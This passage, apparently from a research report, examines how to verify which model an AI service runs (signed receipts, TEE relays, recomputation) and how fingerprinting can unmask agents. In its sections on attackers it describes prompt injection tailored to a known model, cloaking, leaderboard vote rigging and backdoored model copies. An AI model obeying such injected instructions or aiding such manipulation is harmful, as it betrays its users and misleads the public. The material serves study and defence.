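In tests without the TEE hardware, the protection added about 0.44 milliseconds to the 95th-percentile response time for single requests and reduced peak throughput by 21% compared with an ordinary relay. Wang and Tian also sent 30 live requests to a GPT-5.5 endpoint through a relay in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE service. Typical answers took over three seconds, so users wouldn't notice the added delay. Each live contract allowed only one route, and they tested the fallback rules with simulated providers. They also cite an open-source relay by OpenGradient that forwards requests to several providers and signs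 the responses inside Nitro Enclaves.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

Someone who has a model's weights can check an answer by repeating the computation. Random sampling makes this difficult because two honest runs normally produce different texts. Token-DiFR, the method for checking text in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), solves this by having the provider and the verifier use the same seed, the number from which software generates its random choices.

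In a common way of sampling, the model gives each possible token i a score ℓᵢ. The software adds random noise gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i).$$

The verifier feeds the finished answer through its own copy of the model and uses the seed to work out which token t̂ it would have picked at each position. If the provider's token t is different, the gap between the two totals is

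$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat{t}} + T g_{\hat{t}}) - (\ell_t + T g_t).$$

Suppose T is 1 and two tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.5, with noise of 0.3 and 1.0. Their totals are 2.3 and 2.5, so the verifier expects the second token. If the provider returned the first, δ is 0.2. Rounding differences between chips can occasionally cause a gap like this on an honest endpoint, so the verifier averages δ over many tokens. In the experiments, more than 98% of an honest provider's tokens matched exactly.

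With 300 tokens, Token-DiFR could distinguish a 4-bit copy of a model from the original. A random batch from the copy had a larger average gap than a random honest batch over 99.9% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues report that a few thousand tokens are enough to detect 8-bit copies, which the rank test can't detect reliably. Very small changes were harder to detect. For one Qwen model, when the verifier accepted several kinds of hardware as honest, the standard score didn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, even with 10,000 tokens.

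The verifier can choose which answers to check after the provider has sent them, so the provider can't recognize a test and treat it differently. If each answer is long enough to judge by itself, the verifier needs only 29 randomly chosen answers for a 95% chance of catching a provider that diverts 10% of requests. The threshold for a single answer has to be strict, because a false-positive rate of 1% per answer would cause at least one false alarm in a quarter of such audits of honest providers.

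Token-DiFR adds no overhead for the provider. The verifier needs hardware that can run the model, but a model processes finished text three to five times as fast as it generates new text, and checking a small sample is enough. A customer who runs the check has to trust only the copy of the weights. Outsiders can't use the method on Claude or GPT because they don't have the weights.

The provider must also accept seeds and disclose how it samples. Hosts that use vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, can do both, and Karvonen and colleagues have published an integration with it. Greedy decoding, at temperature zero, needs no seed, but if only those requests were checked, a dishonest host could serve the right model only for them.

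In November 2025 the researchers used the temperature-zero version to check five companies hosting Llama 3.1 8B, with about half a million tokens from each. The results for Groq and SiliconFlow were consistent with the precision they advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format and system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A verifier has to know the full input to reproduce the output, so hidden prompts are a problem for recomputation too.

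#### Proof without the weights

A zero-knowledge proof could, in principle, show that a provider computed an answer with particular weights, without revealing the weights or relying on a chip maker. Such proofs are still too slow for practical use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needed 2,646 seconds per token to prove the output of Llama 2 7B, a small and old model. At that speed, the proof for a 2,000-token answer would take about two months.

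### Signed hand-offs

When several companies handle a request, each can sign for what it received. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng et al., 2026) describes TOKENPROV, a protocol that uses these signatures to verify bills. The user first signs an authorization, which might allow two calls to a certain model and set a spending limit. The agent's harness sends each call to a broker, which chooses a provider and forwards the call. At each hand-off, the sender signs a record and the receiver countersigns it. The record of the second hand-off also includes a hash of the first.

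Because both sides keep a copy, a broker can't later claim that the harness ordered a cheaper model. An auditor also matches the calls that providers accepted with the receipts on the bill, one to one. This catches a broker that bills one call twice and leaves out another, even though every receipt has a valid signature and the total adds up.

The protocol added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing while a request ran, and throughput stayed between 94% and 107% of the unprotected system's. The auditor rejected all 1,600 attempts to pass off false records with valid signatures. A simpler signed log with similar cross-checks also rejected all of them, while a log that only authenticated individual records failed in every trial. The cross-checks therefore seem to matter more than the rest of the protocol.

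When the harness, broker and provider colluded on a consistent false account, the auditor accepted it in all 500 trials. The full design also requires a TEE or a cryptographic proof to show what the provider ran. In the speed tests, however, the provider only signed its receipts. The proofs that Du and colleagues timed covered the billing arithmetic and a match between request hashes, not the model's computation.

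#### One missing signature

Suppose a user orders Claude Opus 5, and four companies handle the request.

| Company | Model ordered from it | Model it orders next | Signs a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Relay A | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Relay B | Opus 5 | Haiku 4.5 | No |
| Provider | Haiku 4.5 | None | Yes |

Three of the four companies have signed, but the user can't establish that Opus 5 answered. The provider's signature covers a request whose hash doesn't match the user's. Without a record from relay B, the user can't tell whether that relay changed the requested model or only converted the format. Relay A's record doesn't prove that relay B received a request for Opus 5, because relay B never countersigned it. The user can only conclude that something changed between relay A and the provider. Relay B could also remove the provider's signature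 and return only the answer.

If relay B changed nothing, the chain would stay intact under AEX without relay B's signature, because the user's hash would still match the one the provider signed. Under TOKENPROV, the missing hand-off would still leave the audit incomplete.

### Showing the model only to an auditor

A company can let an auditor verify its model without telling the public which model it is. TOKENPROV similarly protects billing records by keeping prompts and other private details off its public ledger and recording commitments in their place. A commitment works like a hash with a secret random value added, and the company can't change the content afterwards. An authorized auditor receives the content and the secret value and checks that they match the commitment.

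A company that doesn't disclose which model runs its chatbot could publish a cryptographic commitment to the model's name and version. A safety auditor could open the commitment, compare it with the provider's signed responses, and publicly confirm only that the model is the one that passed a certain evaluation. The public would have to trust the auditor. If the company changed models, it would need a new commitment, so outsiders could see that something had changed without learning what.

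The developer of a proprietary model could also give the auditor supervised access to the weights. The auditor could then use Token-DiFR on a sample of real answers, which the public could not do.

Records can still reveal the model through other details. The receipts in Wang and Tian's design show the route, token usage and charge to anyone who sees them, including the relay's operator. They also contain plain hashes, which leave short or predictable requests open to guessing. TOKENPROV's ledger shows the total charge for a request, which could help identify the model because models have different prices.

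### Why would a provider adopt this?

One objection to signed records is that providers have little to gain from them. A relay that secretly substitutes models would give customers evidence against itself. Honest developers also have reason to hesitate, because a signed statement can be used against them in a dispute. Signatures would also let unauthorized resellers prove that they sell genuine access, which a developer that restricts sales by region may not want.

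Overhead is a weaker reason to refuse, since signing takes milliseconds and the measured slowdown from a TEE on a busy chip was small. Some developers also need these checks for themselves. Karvonen and colleagues mention that when Moonshot compared companies hosting its Kimi K2 model, some matched the reference only 61% to 72% of the time on a rough measure of tool use. They also cite a fault at Anthropic that made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone identified it. One of the researchers works at Anthropic, which suggests some interest there but doesn't show that the company uses the method.

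Some researchers want AI services to be verifiable. Guan notes that Zhang and colleagues ended their study of shadow APIs by calling for "lightweight official verification endpoints." Wu and colleagues, who found thousands of unexplained input tokens at several relays, want services to connect instructions, usage and charges through verifiable records. Businesses that pay for those tokens have a financial reason to want the same. But this isn't evidence that customers would pay more for signed answers, and many relay users chose relays for their low prices.

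Common standards would make adoption easier. AEX already uses established standards for canonical JSON, signatures and publishing keys. According to Guan, it still needs profiles for different APIs, shared test cases, independent implementations and agreed rules for finding keys. Karvonen and colleagues want hosts of open models to agree on one sampling method, so that a verifier doesn't need separate software for each host.

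Partial adoption of signatures helps least when a request passes through many companies. If each of four companies independently had an 80% chance of supporting signatures, the chance that all four did would be only 41%. But a developer can sign responses at its own endpoint without waiting for the others. Its direct customers could then check their answers immediately, as could customers of any relay that passes requests and signed responses along unchanged.

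## Attribution tools used to unmask and track deployments

A company can show a signed record to one auditor and to nobody else. It has no such control over its model's behavior, because anyone who receives the outputs can look for fingerprints in them. The tools that expose a dishonest reseller can therefore also unmask a deployment, which means finding out which model it uses when its operator has chosen not to say. This dual use suggests an argument for restricting them:

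1. A test that lets an auditor identify a deployment's model lets anyone with similar access do the same.
2. Knowing the model materially helps attackers, competitors or censors.
3. Restricting the tools would prevent more harm than the lost audits would cause.

If all three premises are true, the tools should be restricted.

Two studies from 2026 test the first premise under demanding conditions. The outsider in them ran a website or online service that an agent visited and, unlike an ordinary auditor, couldn't send prompts to the model directly.

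### Watching an agent browse

A browser agent operates a web browser for its user by clicking, scrolling and typing. In *Known By Their Actions* (2026), Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues had 14 models answer questions on Wikipedia and choose products on Amazon while a script in each page recorded what the agent did and when. They trained a classifier to identify the model from these records, without using the text the model wrote, its network address or its browser settings.

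The researchers report results of up to 96% F1. This score combines precision P, the share of sessions attributed to a model that really came from it, with recall R, the share of the model's sessions that the classifier found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The 96% figure is for one model, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite, on one set of questions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 66% and 75%. The average over all 14 models was also much lower, and it fell further when the classifier was trained and tested under different conditions.

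| What the classifier had trained on | Models | Average F1 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same tasks, website and harness | 14 | 73% to 79% | 7% |
| Other tasks on the same website | 14 | 41% to 56% | 7% |
| The other website | 14 | 26% to 30% | 7% |
| The other harness | 6 | 10% to 21% | 17% |
| Both harnesses | 6 | 74% to 81% | 17% |

The harness matters because it determines which actions an agent can take and how it carries them out. A website doesn't choose its visitors' harnesses, so a classifier trained on only one harness will often be useless. The site could collect records from every common harness, as the last row suggests, or identify the harness first and then apply the matching classifier. Lugoloobi and colleagues cite separate work that distinguished seven browsing agents, most of them commercial products with their own harnesses.

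The classifier relied mostly on timing, especially how long a model paused before acting and how much the pauses varied. These patterns could reflect the host's software or hardware rather than the model. Serving software doesn't seem to fully explain the result, because when the researchers ran three open models on two serving programs, a classifier trained on one program still scored 83% to 84% on the other. They didn't vary the type of chip or the location of the servers, which could also affect the timing.

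Attribution also improves as a site records more events. The average F1 was 27% after 10 events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100. An agent that opens one page and leaves therefore reveals little.

It was hard to tell when a session came from a model missing from the site's list. The researchers left out one model at a time and measured how often a session from it looked less familiar than a session from a listed model. Guessing would give 50%. Most models scored above 60%, and GPT-5.4 reached 84% on one set of tasks. Seed 2.0 Lite, the easiest model to identify when listed, scored only 38% on another set, which made it among the easiest to mistake for a listed model when it was left out. The study assumed that the site already knew its visitor was an agent, and included no human traffic.

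### Asking an agent to choose

An online service can learn more by asking an agent questions. Many websites use puzzles called CAPTCHAs to keep out automated programs, and agents now try to solve them to finish their tasks. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) took advantage of this by replacing the puzzle with multiple-choice questions about preferences. When asked to pick a color of the rainbow, for example, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Flash chose red all 20 times, while GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 always chose blue.

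No single question distinguishes many models, but the combined answers to several questions do. When the researchers queried 25 models directly, ten answers identified the right model 99.0% of the time, and five answers 91.7%. Many of the remaining errors were between closely related models. Grok 4.5, for instance, was misidentified as Grok 4.6 in 6.0% of trials.

Yan and colleagues then tested four widely used agents, each with seven models, on a request for a weather report. Ten answers identified the model 94.1% of the time, and thirty answers, collected over three visits, 99.7%. None of the agents refused the questions, and none asked its user for permission when the service came as a skill, an add-on with instructions for using a service. The skill mentioned a possible verification step. An agent that contacts a service directly may need its user's approval first.

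The context still affected the answers. One of the agents, OpenClaw, adds a notice that outside content is untrusted. This notice reduced accuracy for Claude Sonnet 5 to 67% with ten answers, but accuracy recovered to 96.5% with thirty. Presenting ten questions at once also changed what the models chose. When the reference answers were collected one question at a time, accuracy fell from 87% after one batch to 74% after three. When they were collected in the same batch format, accuracy was 98.7% after one batch.

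CAPTA was better than the browser study at recognizing unlisted models. In a test with 20 listed models and five unlisted ones, the service used thirty answers to reject unlisted models about 90% of the time, while wrongly rejecting listed ones about 5% of the time. Preparing the whole system cost roughly $485 in model usage. Answering 10 to 30 questions costs the agent's user about 5 to 14 cents in tokens.

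These results support the first premise as far as behavior is concerned, provided the model is on the outsider's list. An outsider may have to consider dozens of models, while an auditor usually starts with one claimed model, but the extra checks are inexpensive. Fang and colleagues paid $0.67 or less per KBF audit, so checking a deployment against 25 candidates would cost less than $17 once the questions were ready.

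### What an attacker gains

The most commonly cited danger of unmasking is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page or document that an agent will read. An attacker who knows the model could choose instructions known to work on it. Neither study tested this, as Yan and colleagues leave attacks outside their scope and Lugoloobi and colleagues only describe possible attacks.

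Few experiments measure how much knowing which model an agent uses helps an attacker. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) reports that an injection that referred only to "the model" and "the user" succeeded 12.69% of the time. Using the right names raised success by 4.1%, and wrong guesses lowered it slightly. The gain is modest whether the 4.1% means percentage points (a rate of about 16.8%) or a relative increase (about 13.2%). The model's name alone may have contributed even less, because the test changed the user's name too. However, the test changed only how the message addressed the agent, and didn't include attacks designed for that model.

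There is better evidence that models differ in how vulnerable they are to injections. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in documents that models used to produce compliance paperwork. The average success rate was 89.7% against Qwen2.5 7B, 55.8% against GPT-4o and 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5. An attacker who could recognize these models could target Qwen and avoid Claude, which would leave fewer failed attempts for anyone to notice.

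Such differences don't prove that the attacker would succeed more often overall. Let S(a, M) be the chance that attack a works on model M, and π_M the share of visiting agents that run M. If the attacker can use one attack per visitor, perfect knowledge of the model raises the success rate by

$$G = \sum_M \pi_M \max_a S(a,M) \;-\; \max_a \sum_M \pi_M S(a,M).$$

G is zero if the same attack works best on every model, however much the models differ in resistance.

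Suppose two models are equally common. Attack A succeeds 60% of the time on the first model and 10% on the second. Attack B succeeds 10% of the time on the first and 40% on the second. An attacker who can't tell the models apart should always use A, which succeeds 35% of the time on average. An attacker who always recognizes the model succeeds 50% of the time. If the attacker identifies the model correctly with probability c, the success rate is 0.1 + 0.4c, or 40% when c is 75%. Below 62.5% accuracy, the attacker would do better to ignore the identification and always use A.

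To estimate G for real agents, researchers would need to test many attacks on many current models and see whether the best attack differs between models. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* hints that it might. Four types of injection worked on Claude Sonnet 5 at most 5% of the time, so at least one other type must have worked considerably more often for the average to reach 10.7%. But if that type was also the best one against Qwen, an attacker could use it on both without knowing which model it faced.

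Concealment may matter more to an attacker than a higher success rate. An attacker can put several injections on the same page, but then anyone who inspects the page may find them. As Lugoloobi and colleagues point out, a site that identifies its visitors first can show the injection only to the vulnerable model. A security scanner that runs on another model would get a normal page.

One suggested attack is that a site could make an expensive model waste tokens by giving it confusing pages that provoke long reasoning. The agent's user would pay for the extra tokens. This is plausible, since researchers have already inflated models' reasoning with planted puzzles, but nobody has shown that identifying the model makes the attack much worse.

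### Selective content and surveillance

A shop could show an agent a false discount or a flattering product description that human visitors never see. This is a form of cloaking, and Yan and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration of it against OpenAI's Atlas browser. To do this, the shop only needs to know that the visitor is an agent. If it can also identify the model, it can mislead one model while showing the truth to another, so a consumer group that checks the shop with an agent running on a model the shop doesn't mislead would miss the deception.

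A site could also refuse service to a particular model for legal reasons, to save money or to hurt a competitor. A censor could require sites to turn away agents that run a foreign model. A ban based on fingerprints would be harder to evade than one based on the name an agent gives, but at the accuracy reported in the browser study, it would also turn away many agents that run permitted models. Neither study documents a site that does any of this. Identifying the model also has harmless uses, such as serving a page in a layout that the model handles well.

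Competitors have other reasons to identify the model. Zhao and colleagues, who developed the AgentTrace test, acknowledge that others could misuse attribution for "unauthorized model surveillance or competitive auditing of deployed systems." A company could learn when a rival changes suppliers by repeating a cheap test every week. If the supplier's prices are public, it could also roughly estimate the rival's costs. This could harm the rival commercially, but customers might benefit from the same information. A company's wish to hide its supplier is also a weaker reason to restrict a tool than a threat to users' security.

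### Votes on anonymous leaderboards

Some leaderboards depend on anonymity. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Anyone who can recognize a model can vote for it whenever it appears, so the benefit of unmasking is much clearer here than for prompt injection.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that simple classifiers could identify which models wrote the anonymous answers with very high accuracy. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) measured how much rigging depends on identifying the models correctly. When the attacker could not identify the models in half of the contests, two of the rigging strategies no longer improved the favored model's rank.

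Another strategy, which was more resistant to missing identities, uses votes in all contests, including those in which the favored model doesn't appear. This can work because a leaderboard computes every model's rating from the whole set of results, so a vote against a close rival can lift the favored model past it. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) cites earlier findings that a few hundred well-placed votes can substantially improve a model's rank, and that a model can move by up to five places if 10% of the votes are low quality or hostile. The paper extends the concern to leaderboards for image generators.

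*Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) considers an attacker who submits a model with hidden harmful behavior to a leaderboard and votes it up so that more people will use it. This attacker doesn't need a public attribution tool, because they can train their model to give a recognizable answer to a secret prompt. Restricting such tools would therefore do little to stop this attacker, who has the strongest motive to manipulate the ranking.

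Researchers have also unmasked models on Chatbot Arena to study the leaderboard itself. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), they asked unreleased models who they were and used the answers to assign 64 of them to 10 companies. Another 14 remained unidentified. Models often answer this question incorrectly, so some of the 64 may belong to other companies. Chatbot Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so the researchers' own votes didn't distort the ranking.

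### From a model to a person

Knowing which model an agent runs is very different from knowing whose agent it is. Information theory measures the difference in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. If p_M is the share of agents that run model M, learning the model gives on average

$$H = -\sum_M p_M \log_2 p_M$$

bits. For 25 models this is largest when all are equally common, and then it is log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits. Singling out one agent among a million takes about 20. A site that learned only the model would still have 40,000 agents to choose from.

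In practice the average is lower because some models are more popular than others. If half of all agents ran one model and the other 24 models shared the rest equally, the average would be 3.3 bits. Users of the popular model would reveal one bit, while users of any other model would reveal 5.6.

Classification errors also reduce the information. If a classifier chooses among 14 equally common models with 75% accuracy and spreads its errors evenly, it gives about 2.1 bits, compared with 3.8 for a perfect classifier. Under the same assumptions, CAPTA's 99.0% accuracy on 25 models would give about 4.5 of a possible 4.6 bits.

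A few bits are useful mainly in combination with other traces. If a site also knows a visitor's language, time zone and typical purchases, and each independently narrows the group to a tenth of its size, the 40,000 agents become 40. Knowing the model could also help link two visits after a user has cleared the browser's cookies. This method fails when the user changes models or the agent's developer changes the model for everyone, which happens often.

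Developers can implant fingerprints that identify which customer received a particular copy of a model. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for giving each licensed customer a slightly different copy, which answers a secret prompt with its own code, such as a user ID. The system generates the changes to the weights from a written description, so the developer doesn't have to train every copy separately. In tests on 15 models with up to 7 billion parameters, at least 96% of the implanted fingerprints worked by the researchers' statistical criterion.

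With 10,000 customers, such a code carries about 13 bits, and the developer can match it directly to a name in its files. This gives the developer a legitimate way to find out who leaked a model. But anyone who holds the secret prompts, and no one else, could also use them to recognize the customer behind an anonymously launched product. The main misuse that Chen and colleagues discuss is instead the use of the technique to implant harmful behavior.

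### Defenses for deployers

Deployers can try to hide their agents' fingerprints, but the simplest methods mostly delay identification. Lugoloobi and colleagues added random pauses between an agent's actions. The classifier's accuracy fell sharply, then largely recovered after the researchers retrained it on sessions with pauses. It then relied more on what the agents did, such as where they clicked and which keys they used. Pauses also slow the agent down, with random delays of zero to five seconds adding 100 seconds on average to a task with 40 actions.

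The researchers also told four models to follow a standard shopping procedure, in which they ran one short search and then inspected the results in order. This reduced the classifier's average F1 from 92% to 44%, but retraining on sessions that followed the procedure raised it to 96%. A classifier trained on both kinds of session scored 89% on one and 91% on the other. A private or frequently changing procedure might make the site collect more data, but it wouldn't hide the model for long.

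Instead of instructing the model to behave uniformly, a harness could enforce uniformity, for example by standardizing the timing and position of every click. Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't test this. It might remove more of the signal because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions, but some differences would remain as long as models choose different pages to open.

Raising the sampling temperature to 1.0 lowered CAPTA's accuracy with five questions by less than three percentage points on five models that allow the setting. OpenClaw's warning about outside content was a better defense, but only until the service had collected more answers. A harness could also detect pointless preference questions and either ask the user or choose an option at random, which would reveal nothing about the model. However, a service can mix such questions with real puzzles and deny access to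 agents that fail the puzzles, as Yan and colleagues propose.

Since none of these defenses is reliable, a deployer should assume that an attacker can identify the model. Measures that limit the damage from an injection work whether or not the model is secret. For example, an agent that needs approval before making a payment is safer even when an attacker knows which model it runs.

### Would restricting the tools help?

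Suppose a restriction would prevent a share m of the harm H from misuse, and a share b of the audits, whose total benefit is B. It is worthwhile only if

$$mH > bB.$$

Nobody has measured H or B. There is more to say about the two shares, and they count against a broad restriction.

Restricting these tools would probably prevent only a small share of misuse, because researchers have already published the methods and a determined attacker can rebuild the tools cheaply. CAPTA cost about $485 to prepare. The main set of browser records took three days to collect and cost $2,890 in API fees, and the classifier then trained in about three seconds. Honest auditors, however, would probably obey a restriction, so it could prevent a large share of audits.

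An audit also needs a public method to be credible, so that a reseller accused of substitution can look for mistakes in the test and other researchers can repeat it. If only a few approved organizations had the tools, customers would have to trust those organizations much as they now have to trust resellers.

KBF's method is public, but each auditor can keep its own questions private, so a stranger has no ready-made questions to use. The stranger can still generate new ones, so keeping questions private protects the audit much better than it protects deployments from unmasking.

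Researchers have made quite different choices about what to release and how to discuss misuse:

| Study | What it says about misuse | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Surveillance and competitive auditing are possible | Asked for use only in security, compliance or licensing checks |
| Fang and colleagues | False accusations against honest providers are costly | Published the scripts and withheld the relays' names |
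| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Describes targeted injection, inflated costs and selective content | Published the browser records and the harness |
| Yan and colleagues | Attackers could tailor their methods to the model | Put a demo and reference data online, and promised the code on acceptance |

Nobody has to follow Zhao and colleagues' request. Fang and colleagues' precaution does protect relays from unfair accusations, but it doesn't help a company that wants to keep its model secret.

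Lugoloobi and colleagues justify releasing their data by arguing that anyone can train such classifiers from a small number of records, so restricting access would hinder defensive research without materially affecting attackers. This is mostly convincing, although the release does save attackers the work of collecting the original data. That advantage will shrink as new models and harnesses make the records obsolete.

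Yan and colleagues' paper has no ethics statement, and their choice to put the reference data online first is questionable. The data shows how 25 current models answer the questions, so a service could use it for unmasking more immediately than it could use a description of the method. Other researchers need such data to check the results, but the team could have shared it with them on request and published it once newer models had replaced most of the 25.

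*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* offers a better precedent. The researchers told the Chatbot Arena team about the weakness in August 2024, about five months before the paper appeared, then worked with the team to estimate how many votes an attack would need and what it would cost. Advance notice was particularly useful there because one organization ran the leaderboard and could change it. No single company can fix the fingerprints of 25 models, but the developers of popular agents could use advance notice to add a warning or an approval step before their agents answer unfamiliar verification questions.

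## Who is entitled to know which model was used

Anyone who receives enough of a model's outputs can try to identify the model, but that doesn't give them a right to know which model it is. A right to know can mean that a person may fairly test a service and draw their own conclusions, though the operator owes them no answer. It can also mean that the operator has a duty to tell them.

No law or standard sets a general rule for telling these cases apart. The following four questions are a proposal for doing so:

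1. Does the asker rely on the model's identity? A buyer who pays by the model does, and so does a researcher who publishes results under the model's name. Someone reading an AI-written product description usually doesn't.
2. Did the operator make a claim about it? A seller who names a model invites customers to check. An operator who openly withholds the name hasn't misled anyone about it.
3. What is the least detailed answer that would serve? Often a yes or no is enough, or the name of the company that receives the data.
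4. What happens to someone wrongly named? The worse the consequences, the stronger the evidence needs to be.

If an operator has made a claim about which model it uses, anyone who relies on the model's identity should be free to test that claim, and the operator should answer their questions about it. If the operator has openly declined to name the model, it still owes people who rely on the service a clear warning and the facts they need to decide whether to use it, which might not include the model's name. Someone who doesn't rely on the model and has heard no claim about it can still analyze outputs they obtained lawfully, but has little basis for demanding an answer.

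### Ox Alpha

On 20 August 2026, a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models through one API. OpenRouter's listing, *Ox Alpha* (2026), describes it as a reasoning model for coding and long agent tasks and says the provider has "chosen to remain anonymous during this preview." OpenRouter calls such releases stealth models. SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026) reports that OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, offered the model the same day and advertised a capacity of 100 trillion tokens a day.

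Developers used Ox Alpha heavily. BigGo Finance's *Mystery 'Ox Alpha' Model That Took Silicon Valley by Storm* (2026) gives totals of 343 million requests and 27.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter between 20 and 26 August. The average request was about 79,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. Coding agents resend much of the same text with every request, but many developers probably still gave the model large parts of their code.

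#### How developers identified it

The input-token counts that an API reports can serve as a fingerprint, because developers divide text and video into tokens in different ways. One set of tests compared Ox Alpha with models from the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. For four test videos, Ox Alpha's counts were identical to those of Z.ai's GLM-5V-Turbo. For 25 text prompts, they matched GLM-5.3's apart from a constant 75 extra tokens, which a hidden wrapper around each prompt would explain. The developer Ben Davis was "99% certain" by 21 August that the model belonged to Z.ai's GLM-5 series, reported 李, in *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude，技术特征指向智谱未发布新模型*. (Accounts differ on who ran the video test. 张, in *智谱“认领”神秘AI模型Ox Alpha“牛来”，使用量已达DeepSeek两倍以上*, credits a former Baidu executive.)

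Another developer, unclecode, sent nine probes to the endpoint and found that Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3 on six. His conclusion was more cautious: "matching fingerprints prove shared infrastructure, not identity." Others read the token evidence differently. According to *A free AI model is winning over developers* (Constantin, 2026), a competing analysis pointed to Microsoft's MAI models. Some testers suspected the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi.

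On 26 August Z.ai confirmed that it had built Ox Alpha, identified the model as GLM-5.3-Flash and released its weights, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026). OpenRouter then added the name to its listing. Davis and unclecode had found the right company and series, though nobody could have listed GLM-5.3-Flash as a candidate because Z.ai had not yet released it. Two days before the announcement, GeekPark's *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026) reported an even closer guess, popular among developers, that Ox Alpha was an unreleased version of GLM-5.3 able to handle images and video.

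#### Reasons for anonymity

Z.ai said it wanted to see how developers really used the model and to get accurate feedback before the launch. Alex Atallah, a co-founder of OpenRouter, had given a similar reason for an earlier stealth model, Quasar Alpha. He wanted to learn how people would use and rate a model when they didn't know who had made it. Quasar Alpha turned out to be OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so the practice isn't limited to Chinese companies.

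This is a good reason, because people judge a model partly by its maker's reputation. Anonymity also had other advantages for Z.ai. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) reports that the company was running a cluster of Chinese-made chips under heavy traffic for the first time. A public failure would have been less embarrassing without its name attached. Bloomberg's *Mystery AI model Ox Alpha draws developers with free access* (2026) suggests that anonymity gives companies more freedom to experiment. The mystery also brought free publicity. Z.ai had already tested GLM-5 anonymously in February, as Pony Alpha, and people guessed that it was a new DeepSeek, Grok or Claude model, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*.

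#### Reasons for wanting the name

OpenRouter wrote on the listing that the provider kept all prompts and answers but didn't train on them. Developers were therefore giving their code to a company they couldn't identify, with no way to judge how secure it was, which country's laws applied to it, or whether it would keep its promise.

The name also mattered for legal reasons. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department had put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American goods, software and technology to listed organizations. An American company that sent Ox Alpha export-controlled source code may have needed a license without knowing it. Many businesses also have to approve a supplier before employees can send it company data. GeekPark cites a developer as saying that an anonymous model can hardly get through this process and may no longer be available when it ends.

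Users who tried to find out what would happen to their data got conflicting answers. OpenCode advertised zero retention for its own route to the model. Le Recul's *Une IA anonyme a récolté le code de milliers de développeurs* reports that a viral French video made the same claim about Ox Alpha in general, and suggests that people had read "not used for training" as "not kept." Le Recul also found that the July version of OpenRouter's general terms for stealth models, then in force, allowed training on customers' content. OpenRouter's main terms did not refer to those terms until 7 July, according to ConductAtlas (2026), so some users may never have seen them.

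#### What the users were entitled to

Who held their data mattered more to most users than which model was answering. Before sending anything, users should have been able to learn which company would keep their prompts, or at least its country and whether it was on the Entity List. They had no comparable need for the model's name and version, and OpenRouter didn't deceive anyone about the model's identity, because it openly withheld it.

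Z.ai could reasonably object that naming the company would have ended the blind test, and that even disclosing its country and legal status would have made it much easier to identify. But the test could have stayed blind if OpenRouter had stored the prompts itself and given Z.ai statistics about them, or if Z.ai had kept no prompts. A developer that wants both anonymity and a copy of everything should expect to give users more information than Z.ai did.

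A wrong guess could also do harm. Anyone who believed that Microsoft was behind Ox Alpha might have sent it code they would not have sent to an unknown company. Investors were interested too, and Zhipu's shares closed about 12% higher on the day after the announcement. In March, Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (2026) described speculation that a stealth model called Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek's next system. Xiaomi later said the model was its own. If Hunter Alpha had performed badly, DeepSeek could have suffered for a competitor's work.

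### Other cases

#### A buyer testing a reseller

A buyer who pays a reseller for a named model has the clearest claim to know whether they received it. The reseller has said it supplies that model, so the buyer should be free to test the endpoint without the reseller's agreement. A yes or no is enough, because the buyer can ask for a refund without knowing which model was used instead. The reseller can therefore answer a complaint without revealing its suppliers to every customer, although it may have to show its records to an auditor.

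An honest reseller that is falsely accused could lose much of its business. The buyer can avoid most of this harm by complaining privately first. This applies even to shadow APIs. Their customers may also want to know whether the access is authorized, because a developer that discovers an unauthorized reseller can cut off everyone who depends on it.

#### A licensor testing a product

A company that publishes weights under a license has a reason to know which products use them, whatever the products' makers have claimed. Cursor, for example, could not have avoided any conditions on Kimi K2.5 by staying silent about the base model of Composer 2. The second question matters less here because the licensor's claim rests on its own rights in the weights.

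The licensor needs to know only whether the product descends from its model. It isn't entitled to know what else went into the product, such as the developer's training data, which may be the more valuable part. If the developer denies the connection, an independent expert could compare the two models' weights and report only whether they are related.

Licensors also need to be careful when testing many products. If a lineage test flags 1% of unrelated models, a licensor that tested 500 unrelated products would get about five false matches. Privately questioning those five companies would do little damage, but publishing their names could scare off customers and investors.

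#### An investigator tracing a malicious output

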